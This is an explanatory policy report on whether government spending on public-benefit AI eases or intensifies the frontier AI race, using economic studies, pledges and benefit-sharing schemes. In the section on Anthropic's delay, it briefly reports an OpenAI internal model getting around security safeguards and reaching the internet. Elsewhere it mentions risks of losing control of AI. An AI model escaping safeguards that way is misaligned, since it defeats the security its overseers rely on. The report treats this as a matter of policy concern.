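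People may respond to competition differently from the rational players in the models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports that players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game, in which an unsafe move advances a company by 1.5 steps instead of 1 but increases its risk of losing everything. In that game, advanced language models followed more extreme strategies than people did. Neither experiment involved real companies or the sums their managers handle. But if managers react to falling behind as the players did, a subsidy that helps one frontier developer pull ahead could make the others more reckless, even if that developer spends the whole subsidy on safety.

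## Whether public-benefit spending slows the race or feeds it

A government that pays for hospital software or disease research can unintentionally affect the AI race. Its projects may slow the race by drawing chips and engineers away from frontier developers, or by giving those developers an income that doesn't depend on being first. They may also speed it up by funding the developers' next models, creating new competitors or improving tools that armies use. There is little evidence on any of these effects, and the best of it comes from studies of other questions.

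### Competing for chips and staff

Suppose a government spends $7 billion on public-benefit AI, about 1% of the capital expenditure that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft plan for 2026, and half of the money buys computing that frontier developers would otherwise have used. Those developers would lose about 0.5% of their capacity. If training took proportionally longer, a model that needed a year would arrive about two days late. The actual delay would probably be shorter, because companies with this much money can outbid a public project or order more chips.

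Losing staff could hurt a frontier developer more, because few people know how to train a frontier model. A developer that lost 50 of them might fall behind by months. But a tuberculosis project mostly needs radiologists, clinic managers and engineers who can adapt existing models. A public project that hired many frontier researchers would probably be building a frontier model itself, and so joining the race.

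### Steady civilian income

A company that depends on investors' money has to keep persuading them that it is ahead. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and argues that regulation can change what the market rewards. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, similarly says that commercial pressure can spur a race to the bottom. A ten-year contract to run a tax agency's software might let a developer delay a risky model without running short of money.

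The companies with the steadiest income haven't slowed down. Alphabet raised its spending plans in July 2026 despite its large advertising income. It is probably spending partly to protect that income, since a rival's chatbot could take customers away from Google Search.

Income from public contracts would ease the pressure to race only if a company could keep it while moving slowly. A contract that the government reopens every year for the most capable model adds to that pressure. A long contract gives the winner more security, but it also makes winning more valuable, which gives bidders a reason to hurry beforehand. A contract that avoids both problems would be hard to design, and no government appears to have tested one.

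### Public money for frontier developers

Governments often buy public-benefit AI from companies already in the AI race. The direct payments are small so far. Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $100 million a year, about 0.5% of its annualised revenue in early 2026. But government approval can be worth more than the contract because it affects what other customers buy. Anthropic says the Pentagon's decision to exclude it had this effect.

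A government could try to limit the harm by buying from the most careful developer. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that such a company can lead others to be more careful too. Amodei tells people who join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to say so to the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies soon take more interest in it. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

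Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's pursuit of the lead pushes other companies to race too, and that Anthropic could set a good example from second place. Neither writer measures how strongly rivals respond, but Amodei's concession means that even a supporter of this strategy expects funding a careful leader to speed up the field.

### New competitors and shared tools

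National programmes can also add competitors. If the European Union's planned AI gigafactories mainly serve hospitals and small companies, frontier developers have no reason to react. But a gigafactory that produced a model nearly as good as the best would narrow the leader's advantage and add to the pressure to race.

The most direct example would be a government project to reach advanced AI before other countries. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, consider an American version. They expect it to limit criminals' and terrorists' access to dangerous models, but rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as high. They also rate continued competition between lightly regulated companies as extremely unsafe. These ratings are their own judgments, and both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an eventual worldwide halt.

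Public money can feed the race even when it adds no competitor, because better general-purpose tools have military as well as civilian uses. If a health service pays a developer to make the developer's main language model reason more reliably, the Pentagon can buy the improved model. A set of labelled chest X-rays from small children has much less military value. The risk therefore depends on what a supplier can reuse after finishing the public work. Economists have studied this kind of reuse in China's facial recognition industry.

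### Police contracts and commercial software in China

*Data-intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2022) examines whether Chinese companies that work for the police go on to make more commercial software. A police contract can take up engineers who could have worked on commercial products, but it may also give the company surveillance video for training algorithms. The company can reuse the video or the algorithms to make a product for shops.

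They identified 7,837 facial recognition companies and matched them to government contracts and official software registrations. Among companies whose first contract came from a public security agency, they classed the contract as data-rich if the area had more high-resolution cameras per person than the median, and data-scarce if it had fewer.

The study compares companies before and after a contract, companies that had received a contract with those that had not yet received one, and data-rich contracts with data-scarce ones. The last comparison helps separate the effect of data from other advantages of working for the state, such as money and political connections. Before their contracts, the companies' output had followed similar trends.

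| Extra software after a data-rich contract, compared with a data-scarce one | Over three years | Increase on the level before the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial products | 1.9 | 20.2% |
| Government products | 2.9 | 51.9% |

The work for the state therefore didn't displace commercial work on balance. Companies also bid lower prices for data-rich contracts, which suggests they valued the data. The estimate for commercial products is fairly imprecise, with a plausible range of about 0.8 to 2.9. The software that sorted products by type of customer agreed with human labels only 72% of the time, though stricter sorting gave similar results.

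The study covers only facial recognition, an industry with unusual data. *Data-Intensive Innovation and the State* (Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman, 2020), an earlier summary of the research, links government data to China's leadership in AI as a whole, but a comparison of companies in one industry can't support such a broad claim. Frontier language models learn mostly from text and computer code, so street video would help them less.

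The study suggests that in contracts for public-benefit AI, the terms on data matter as much as the price. A health service could require developers to do any training with patient records on the service's own computers and leave the resulting model there. That would limit what a frontier developer could carry over to other products, but it would also stop a small company from reusing the work in a product for another country's clinics.

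### Defence research and private research

The broader evidence on public contracts comes from defence. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) examined whether government research funding replaces private funding or attracts more of it, using data on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual French companies.

Moretti and colleagues studied how private research responds to public funding by using changes in defence research budgets, which often follow wars and political decisions rather than an industry's prospects. They predicted how much each industry would receive from a change in the national budget, then measured how private research responded to the predicted amount. Simply comparing industries by the funding they received would mislead, because governments may choose industries that are already growing.

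Moretti and colleagues found that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a rise of about 5% in privately funded research in the same industry or company. Employment of researchers also rose, so the money did more than raise their pay, the problem Goolsbee identified in the United States. Private research also increased in the same industry in other countries. The extra private research raised productivity, whereas Fieldhouse and Mertens found no lasting rise in productivity after increases in American defence research.

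The 5% figure can't simply be applied to AI, because it comes from industries in which governments paid for a much larger share of research. The US government's known AI awards in 2024 came to $5.9 billion, so a 10% increase would cost about $0.6 billion. American AI companies raised $285.9 billion in private funding in 2025, and a 5% rise in that funding would be about $14 billion. Each public dollar would then have to attract about $24 of private money, which is hard to believe.

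### Why neither study measures a race

Companies can do more research or release more software without cutting precautions to beat a rival. Neither study recorded how long companies tested their products, how far ahead the leader was or how its rivals responded. Some of the additional research may have made products safer.

The increase in private research abroad comes closest to showing a race. If American defence spending leads French companies in the same industry to do more research, they may be trying to keep up, but they may also be learning from American discoveries or supplying parts to American companies. These explanations have very different implications for safety, but all would produce the same rise in research spending.

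The Chinese study's method hides any race that affects the whole industry. Beraja and colleagues removed changes common to all companies in each six-month period to isolate the effect of data. If every company had sped up because its rivals were winning police contracts, that shared increase would not appear in the estimate.

A direct test would compare frontier developers' behaviour before and after a rival won a large public contract. Researchers would need to know how long each developer tested its models and how much of its computing power it used for safety. Until they have this data, crowding in is a reason to expect public contracts to feed the race, but it doesn't prove it.

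### China's AI Plus plan

China offers a large test of whether a government can turn an AI industry toward applications. In August 2025, its State Council published the AI Plus plan, which calls for international cooperation and wider use of AI in science, industry, consumer products, public welfare and government. The plan aims for new AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030.

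The plan directs ministries and local governments to support its goals through public spending, purchasing and long-term state investment. Because it doesn't set a single budget, nobody can add up exactly what it has paid for. It also goes well beyond applications, calling for better foundation models, more coordinated computing and support for open-source developers, all of which help companies compete at the frontier.

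Competition didn't visibly ease afterwards. In September 2025, a month after the plan appeared, Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, described artificial superintelligence as the company's goal. He said Alibaba would spend more than the 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) it had already promised for AI and cloud computing. In November 2026 Amodei still estimated that American companies' models were rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Meanwhile the four large American companies were nearly tripling their capital expenditure between 2024 and 2026.

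This doesn't show that AI Plus intensified the race. American restrictions on chip exports and the success of earlier Chinese models also influenced companies, and we can't observe what they would have done without the plan. But anyone who expects a state push toward applications to calm frontier competition has to explain why such a large one had so little visible effect after more than a year.

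### Is the race exaggerated?

China's emphasis on applications can also suggest that its government isn't trying to win the race that many Americans describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint to superintelligence. He and the philosopher Stephen Cave warned in 2018 that talk of a race could do harm even if no race existed, because it makes cooperation look naive and encourages governments to rush. If such talk leads the United States to speed up, China has a reason to do the same, and a real race can begin.

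American supporters of winning the AI race worry that an autocracy with much better AI could use it for repression at home and coercion abroad. The US government called its July 2025 AI strategy *Winning the Race*. Amodei writes that authoritarian states must not build AI first, and Semafor summarised an earlier essay of his as urging democracies to outpace autocracies while taking care to avoid catastrophe. A large lead would also give American developers time for safety work, as the Δ/e result suggests.

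That last argument depends on the leader using the time. Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing. Mowshowitz thinks the lead is at least long enough for reasonable precautions, and notes other ways to hold China back, such as chip controls.

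The two sides are partly talking about different races. China's leaders may not be sprinting to superintelligence, even while companies in both countries compete fiercely for customers and investment. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts, who ranked competitive dynamics among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts saw a 16.6% chance that competitive dynamics would cause catastrophic harm within five years if nobody added new safeguards. They expected practical safeguards to bring that below 10%.

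These are opinions, and the study's definition of catastrophe includes financial losses above $100 billion, which is far short of human extinction. Ó hÉigeartaigh is one of its many co-authors, which shows that someone can think the story of a US–China sprint is exaggerated and still take competition seriously.

The disagreement affects public-benefit spending because it shapes how officials justify the money. If they present a health programme as part of a contest with China, they have a reason to give the contract to a frontier developer and to judge the programme by whether the country stays ahead. They can choose the cheapest product that works if the stated aim is to treat more patients. Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning therefore applies even to programmes unrelated to weapons.

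### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security and alignment first. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

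Lifland's team estimates that the delay will push back dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true effect is slightly larger. Anthropic's researchers can keep developing better methods while pretraining is delayed, so most of the work that leads to more capable AI continues.

Waiting periods have a larger effect in the same forecasts. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before it uses each new frontier model to help improve the next one. Lifland expects that if developers did this throughout the period of fastest progress, AI that can fully automate AI research would arrive about two weeks later, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by 3.5 to five months. These estimates are medians of very wide ranges, and those for the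 longer wait assume the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

The forecasts estimate when dangerous capabilities will arrive, so they don't measure what Anthropic gains from the six weeks. Better security could stop someone from stealing a model even if it arrived on almost the same date. Some outsiders doubt that Anthropic gave up much. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use the chips for later stages of training.

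Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI had also delayed training its most powerful models in September, after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. But OpenAI was responding to its own incident, so its delay isn't evidence that one company's restraint spreads to another.

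In a less encouraging earlier case, Anthropic held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it was unsure of the model's safety, Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Claude was released to the public, and competition grew much fiercer. A report summarised by Fudan University likewise concludes that a pause by one laboratory would achieve much less than a verified pause by leading laboratories in several countries.

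If six weeks of deliberate restraint by a leading developer moves the forecast by days, public-benefit projects that use a few of its chips will probably move it less. A government that wants to slow the race would do better to set a waiting period for every frontier developer than to rely on projects such as hospital software to slow them down.

### Funding safety and defence first

Differential technology development is a different rule for choosing projects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002 speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it, so that protection arrives before the danger. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in a 2022 paper and distinguished three kinds of protective technology. Safety technologies make a risky product less dangerous, defensive technologies protect people from it, and substitutes provide the same benefit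 with less risk.

In AI, a method for finding hidden goals in a model would be a safety technology, and software that repairs security flaws would be a defensive one. A small program that only reads chest X-rays could be a substitute for a general-purpose model that can also help a hacker.

This rule ranks projects differently from one based on who benefits and who pays. Tuberculosis software is an excellent public-benefit project but does little to reduce the dangers of AI. Research on securing frontier models may reduce them a great deal, even if it mostly helps large companies that could afford to pay for it. A biosecurity laboratory such as the one in Britain's AI package can satisfy both rules.

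Safety tools can also make AI more capable. Researchers developed training from human feedback partly to make models follow people's intentions, and it helped turn language models into popular commercial chatbots. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever runs it first, including attackers. Barnett and Scher add that some threats, such as biological weapons, appear much easier to create than to defend against, so defences may never catch up, even with extra money.

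Supporters can answer that the order of arrival matters more than whether a tool has any dangerous use. If a grant brings a defence forward by six months and the corresponding threat forward by two, people gain four months of protection, but the grant does harm if those numbers are reversed. Fudenberg and Koh's model has a similar condition. However, nobody can forecast such dates with much confidence.

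Funders can favour protective projects that are hard to repurpose for harm. Paying hospitals to install security updates helps defenders almost exclusively, whereas a model that is better at finding software flaws may also help attackers. Similarly, vaccines are harder to misuse than models that predict which viruses spread best. This approach won't settle every case, but it helps funders avoid some of the worst investments without an exact forecast of their effects.

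### Likely effects of each kind of policy

In the table, "evidence" means that researchers have measured a similar effect, though often in another industry. "Argument" covers reasoning, mathematical models and forecasts. No entry about race pressure rests on direct evidence.

| Policy | Effect on what AI developers build | Effect on race pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Grants for specialised public-benefit tools | More work on the chosen problem, though it may fade when the money stops (evidence) | Almost none (argument) |
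| Promises to buy a finished product | More supply of products that are nearly ready (evidence from vaccines) | Almost none if the product is specialised (argument) |
| Computing for universities and small companies | More research outside the largest companies (argument) | Little, unless it creates another frontier developer (argument) |
| Public contracts for general-purpose models | Little change of direction (argument) | Slight increase (argument) |
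| Security contracts that come with valuable data | More government and commercial software (evidence from China) | Probable increase (argument) |
| Defence research funding | More private research in the same industries (evidence) | Probable increase (argument) |
| A national project to build frontier AI | Depends on the government's priorities (argument) | Increase, unless the project puts safety first and rivals follow (argument) |
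| A tax on digital advertising | Modest shift away from engagement-driven uses (argument) | Unclear (argument) |
| Funding for safety and defensive tools | More protective research (argument) | Decrease if safety advances faster than capability (argument) |
| A delay by one frontier developer | None (argument) | Very little change (argument) |
| A waiting period for all frontier developers | Little change (argument) | Decrease, if governments can enforce it (argument) |

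## Sharing the gains with rivals and poorer countries

Benefit sharing means giving other countries, firms or the public a claim on the gains from AI, whoever develops it. The strategic argument for it is that a country or company has less reason to race if it will receive part of the gains even when a rival wins. Benefit sharing also has a simpler purpose, which is to help people in poorer countries, and it can do that even if it doesn't affect the race.

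In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a 2025 report for the AI policy research group GovAI, Dennis, Manning and colleagues suggest that a leading country could promise part of its profits and useful technology to a country that is further behind. If that country believes the promise, it may do better by cutting its own AI investment than by entering a risky race.

Suppose racing would cost a country $60 billion and give it a one-in-ten chance of a prize worth $1 trillion. That chance is worth $100 billion on average, so racing leaves the country $40 billion ahead. The leader offers it 5% of the prize, or $50 billion, to stay out, which would make the leader certain to win. The country should accept if it trusts the leader. But if it sees only a 50% chance of being paid, the offer is worth $25 billion and racing is the better choice. The chance of being paid has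 to be at least 80% for the offer to match the $40 billion it expects from racing.

Governments often break such promises. The United Nations asks rich countries to spend 0.7% of national income on foreign aid, but only five of 31 OECD countries exceeded that target in 2023. No court can make a state pay. The leading country can win some trust by paying in yearly instalments while its rival keeps to agreed limits, so that neither side risks much at once. But it has less reason to keep paying once it has won the race and no longer needs the rival's restraint.

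### Why military advantage is hard to share

The gains must also be shareable. A company that wins a market can pay a losing rival out of its profits, but a country can't share a decisive military advantage with its rival, because the advantage consists of being stronger than that rival. If it hands over equally good targeting or cyberattack systems, the advantage disappears. Paying the rival instead is a poor substitute, since a country that can't defend itself can't be sure of keeping the money.

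Barnett and Scher think that AI might produce such an advantage and that countries might sabotage each other's projects to prevent it. They mention benefit sharing as a possible route from that standoff to a verified agreement, but only as a research question.

Some security benefits are easier to share. The United States gives satellite-tracking data to other governments, including China's, to prevent collisions in orbit. Dennis and colleagues suggest sharing AI that defends computer networks or detects disease outbreaks, because attacks and infections cross borders. They also consider whether a dominant United States might offer its competitors limited benefits to reassure them that their basic interests were safe, but expect this to be politically difficult.

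Sharing technology with a rival can make the race worse. Dennis and colleagues cite models in which sharing narrows the gap and tempts a lagging country into a race it would otherwise have avoided. Sharing profits is safer in this respect, although the rival could spend the money on chips.

Most poorer countries aren't racing to build frontier models, so they matter more as treaty members than as rivals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes proposals to attract them with AI technology and resources, much as the Atoms for Peace programme offered civilian nuclear technology. Under one proposal, countries certified as safe would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Wide membership would make evasion harder, but the treaty would ease the race only if the leading countries joined too.

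### Access, computing, money and technology transfer

Forms of benefit sharing differ in how easily the giver can take the benefit back and what a hostile recipient could do with it.

| What the giver hands over | Who can withdraw it | Main security risk |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a model over the internet | The developer or its government, at any time | Misuse, though the developer can monitor and block users |
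| A model's weights | Nobody, once people have copied them | Users can remove safeguards, and nobody can recall the model |
| Time on chips abroad | The cloud company or its government | Training a dangerous model, unless the provider checks |
| Chips and data centres | The supplier can stop repairs and replacements | Resale, or use for military work |
| Money | The payer, before each payment | Indirect, since money can buy chips or weapons |
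| Training methods and skills | Nobody, once people have learned them | Another frontier developer |

The giver and the recipient of a benefit have opposing interests in whether it can be withdrawn. Model weights and skills give a country the most independence because nobody can take them back, but this also makes them the most lasting risk. Access to a model over the internet is safer for the developer but leaves the user dependent on the developer's goodwill. In January 2025, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude were all unavailable in China, Russia, Iran, Belarus, North Korea and Syria.

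Price can also keep people from using AI. A $20 monthly ChatGPT subscription then cost at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. Companies have some commercial reason to lower prices themselves, and OpenAI later introduced an Indian subscription for 399 rupees, less than $5. Dennis and colleagues accept that benefit sharing may be unnecessary if market competition spreads AI quickly enough. But a cheaper subscription won't help the roughly one-third of the world's people who lack reliable internet access.

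A university can use shared computing to train a small model, adapt a large one or run a medical program. Donors can offer it through the cloud without shipping hardware, and a cloud provider can check that customers aren't training high-risk models. Governments can still interrupt the supply. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many advanced chips most countries could buy, then dropped them in May, so a country planning a data centre that spring had to plan for it both with and without the limits.

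Technology transfer covers training methods, data and the people who know how to use them. It is hard to do piecemeal because chips are of little use without engineers, who often leave. By one count that Dennis and colleagues cite, only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India stayed there in 2022. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) proposes a "Frontier AI Collaborative" that would pool countries' money to acquire or develop AI for people whom commercial developers neglect. The paper presents the idea that this could also ease competition between states as more speculative.

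Money lets recipients choose what to buy. A health ministry may need nurses or electricity more than a language model, and cash can pay for either. Someone must then decide whether to give the money to governments or directly to individuals. Governments may misuse it, while paying individuals directly can look like foreigners deciding how a country spends its income.

### The windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) sets out the most detailed plan for sharing profits. An AI company would sign a binding contract to give away a rising share of its profits if they became extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. In the paper's illustrative version, the company gives away none of its profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of the part between 1% and 10%, and 50% of anything above that.

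O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion before tax in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

| Part of the profit | Amount | Rate | Donation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | $268 billion | 0% | $0 |
| From 0.1% to 1% | $2,412 billion | 1% | $24 billion |
| Above 1% | $2,320 billion | 20% | $464 billion |
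| Total | $5,000 billion | 9.8% on average | $488 billion |

That would be an enormous sum for charity, but it would leave the winner with over 90% of its profit. In the example based on Bova and colleagues' race model, a pledge of about 10% barely improved safety, and complete safety required about 83%. The illustrative brackets can never reach that level, since even a company whose profits equalled world output would give away only about 47%. O'Keefe and colleagues designed the clause mainly to spread wealth and support people who lose their jobs, and it would need much steeper rates to ease a race.

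Bova and colleagues also assume that the prize can be divided like money. They mention market share and economic power as other possible prizes, but a company can't give away a tenth of its influence over a government as easily as a tenth of its profit.

### Enforcing the clause, and who has signed

The promise costs a company little while a windfall is unlikely and distant. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a company in 2019 with a 1% chance of earning that $5 trillion a year from 2060 onward. At a discount rate of 10% a year, its expected donations would cost about $650 million at the time of signing, only somewhat more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. If the windfall were ten years away and had a 10% chance, the same calculation would give about $170 billion. A company therefore has a much stronger reason not to sign if it waits until a windfall looks likely and near.

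A company that had signed might try to avoid paying. It could move profits to a subsidiary, so O'Keefe and colleagues would count the profits of the whole corporate group. It could sell its most valuable AI to a company that hadn't signed, but the sale price would count as profit. Heavy spending is harder to deal with, because a company that keeps putting its income into data centres may report modest profits for years while its power and share price grow.

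Someone also has to be able to sue if a company breaks the contract, so the contract would be with a separate organisation that receives and distributes the money. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, has been researching one such organisation, the Windfall Trust, in which everyone on Earth would hold a share. A lawsuit may not stop a company that has already built extremely powerful AI, but Bova and colleagues are more optimistic about the period before that, because in their model companies that have signed rarely want to withdraw when they learn who is ahead.

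No leading AI developer is known to have signed a windfall clause. OpenAI came closest when it capped its investors' returns and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent, but it removed the cap when it restructured in October 2025. Leading AI companies all claim to benefit humanity, as *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) observes, but their obligations are much narrower than their stated aims.

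Anthropic's pledge to a public benefit fund, announced in October 2026, resembles the clause in that the share can rise. If stockholders approved, the fund would start with 5% of the company's shares, and the board could add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a base, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026). If these rises compound, a tenfold increase in value would bring the fund's stake to 15%. Investors valued Anthropic at nearly $1 trillion earlier that year, which would make the first 5% worth almost $50 billion.

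The fund will be a limited liability company, so it can disclose less than an American foundation and doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. Anthropic had not said who would run the fund or receive its money when Pollard and Grantham-Philips (2026) reported the plan in *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans to share*. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told them that it "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future". Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's founders have separately pledged to give away 80% of their own wealth. Neither the fund nor the founders' pledge promises anything to OpenAI or China, so they give Anthropic's rivals little reason to slow down.

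### Pledges to poorer countries

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI, a fund for open data, software and other AI projects in the public interest. Its founders announced $400 million and hoped to reach $2.5 billion within five years. Even if the fund reached that target, poorer countries would receive only part of the money, because the fund isn't only for them.

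The sums announced at the February 2026 summit in New Delhi were far larger, but most were business investments. The Indian companies Reliance and Adani announced plans worth about $110 billion and $100 billion, chiefly for data centres and the energy to run them. Microsoft said it was on course to invest $50 billion in developing countries by 2030. These projects may bring jobs and cheaper computing, but their owners expect to earn the money back and favour places with many paying customers.

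At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund to help developing countries acquire AI skills, data and computing. The UN's AI advisory body had proposed such a fund in 2024. Contributions would be voluntary.

| Programme | Amount | What the figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Current AI (2025) | $400 million | Starting commitments |
| UN global fund (2026) | $3 billion | A target for voluntary contributions |
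| Microsoft in developing countries (2026) | $50 billion by 2030 | Planned investment, mostly commercial |
| AI for African development, from Britain, Canada, the US, the Gates Foundation and others (2023) | $100 million | A commitment to fund programmes |
| Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI, led by the US (2024) | $100 million | A pledge for training and access |
| Horizon 1000, from the Gates Foundation and OpenAI (2026) | $50 million | Money, technology and technical help |
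| US Export-Import Bank (2020–2023) | Nearly $8 million | Approved financing for buyers of American AI |

None of these figures measures money that reached a clinic, farm or school. The Export-Import Bank's figure is the closest to an actual payment because officials had approved it, but it is the smallest in the table and was for exports. By comparison, the Global Fund's $193 million for tuberculosis screening is more than many of the newer funds have promised.

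Governments can also stop aid they have already begun to pay. In 2025 the United States closed its aid agency, USAID, after cancelling most of its programmes. A ministry that had built a service around American funding had to find another donor or shut the service down.

The World Bank's largest contribution may be to basic infrastructure. In 2024 it approved a programme of about $2.5 billion to bring internet access and digital services to more than 180 million people in eastern and southern Africa by 2032. Most of that isn't AI spending, but only 37% of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023, and the rest can't use many AI services. Dennis and colleagues recommend such infrastructure, along with specialised applications for health and farming, as forms of sharing that donors can start immediately with little security risk.

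### Measured results in schools, clinics and farming

In 2024 a World Bank team tested AI tutoring in Edo State, Nigeria. For six weeks, secondary-school students used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot after school with a teacher's guidance. A lottery decided which students were offered the sessions. Those offered them scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the others on a test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The gain in English alone was about 0.23 standard deviations, which is large for such a short programme. But the other students received no extra lessons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the chatbot from the effect of more time with a teacher.

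Horizon 1000 aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary-care clinics and their surrounding communities by 2028, beginning in Rwanda. The best evidence for this kind of tool comes from an earlier study by OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. The study covered nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians whose software warned them of possible mistakes made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without the software. However, patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries, and OpenAI was helping to test its own product.

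India's government sent AI-based forecasts of the 2025 monsoon to 38 million farmers. In telephone surveys in two states, 31% to 52% of respondents said they had changed their planting decisions. A forecast costs almost nothing to send to one more farmer, so even a small benefit could justify sending it. However, the surveys didn't measure harvests or income, and farmers who acted on a wrong forecast could have lost money.

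### Does aid create dependence on the donor's companies?

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing can leave a country more vulnerable. The country may plan its services around a foreign model and then lose access. A donor may also forbid it to develop competing models, or require it to use one company's cloud. If a health ministry stores its records in that company's format and trains its staff on the company's software, switching to another provider becomes expensive even without a formal restriction.

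One reply is that donors can write contracts that make it easier to leave a supplier. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends open standards, software that users can move between suppliers, and contractual safeguards for data and model weights. It also suggests that development banks help pay for computing in poorer countries and that independent reviewers check who gets it. These measures reduce dependence but don't end it, since nearly every country still buys its advanced chips from a few foreign companies. A district with no radiologist may also have no other realistic way to get X-rays read than foreign software.

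In *Bending the arc of AI towards the public interest*, the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argues that many public-interest projects try to solve problems caused by technology with more technology. She warns that better health data in the hands of large companies could benefit those companies massively without benefiting the public. She would rather fund independent audits, investigative journalism, unions and technology that communities design for themselves, such as Māori language tools.

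Her warning applies well to a donor who starts with a chatbot and looks for a use, but less to tuberculosis screening, where health workers had a known problem and could test whether the software helped. Birhane's audits would be useful there too, because clinics need to know when a program fails. A donor could set aside part of each grant for an evaluator that the supplier doesn't choose.

### The US export programme and competition with China

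In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that rivalry between the United States and China strongly influences who receives AI's benefits. Both governments offer AI partly to win allies. China named shared benefits as a principle of its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative and has promised to help poorer countries with infrastructure. In 2025 it also proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai.

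The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created by executive order in July 2025, is more openly commercial. It invites groups of American companies to sell complete packages of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures, and applications for areas such as health, education and farming. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and help with feasibility studies. The order's stated aims include preserving American technological dominance and reducing other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

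A package could help a country that lacks the staff to assemble a system from many suppliers. A hospital group might get working software years sooner than through a UN fund that has not yet raised its money. But the buyer or a lender still has to pay, and the poorest countries are the least attractive customers. A country that buys every layer from one group of companies will also find it hard to replace any of them.

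Defenders of such programmes can reply that a donor's terms matter more than its motives, and that competition between two suppliers improves the terms. A government that can choose between American and Chinese offers can insist on keeping patient records in the country and on being free to change models later. Freely downloadable Chinese models already strengthen its bargaining position. Small countries have less bargaining power, but they could buy together, as many already do for vaccines and medicines.

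That defence works for the recipient countries, but it doesn't show that the export programme eases the race. The programme offers China no share of the gains. It gives American frontier developers more customers if they stay ahead and Chinese officials a reason to subsidise rival packages. A recipient country could therefore get better and cheaper AI from this competition while the United States and China raced harder.

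## What earlier technology races show

The United States has used technology to win allies before. In the 1950s it offered other countries nuclear reactors and training, partly because it expected the Soviet Union to do the same. Governments and foundations later paid for civilian or shared work during the races to reach the Moon and to read human DNA, and after the nuclear arms race, when many Soviet weapons scientists lost their incomes. Researchers have had decades to study what the money achieved.

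### Atoms for Peace

President Eisenhower announced Atoms for Peace at the United Nations in December 1953. Under the program, the United States would help other countries use nuclear energy for research, medicine and electricity if they promised not to build weapons with it. Within a year it had signed agreements with more than two dozen countries. It trained their scientists, declassified hundreds of studies and helped build small research reactors. In return, recipients were supposed to accept safeguards, accounting rules and inspections to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which Eisenhower proposed in his speech, opened in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear energy and run the inspections.

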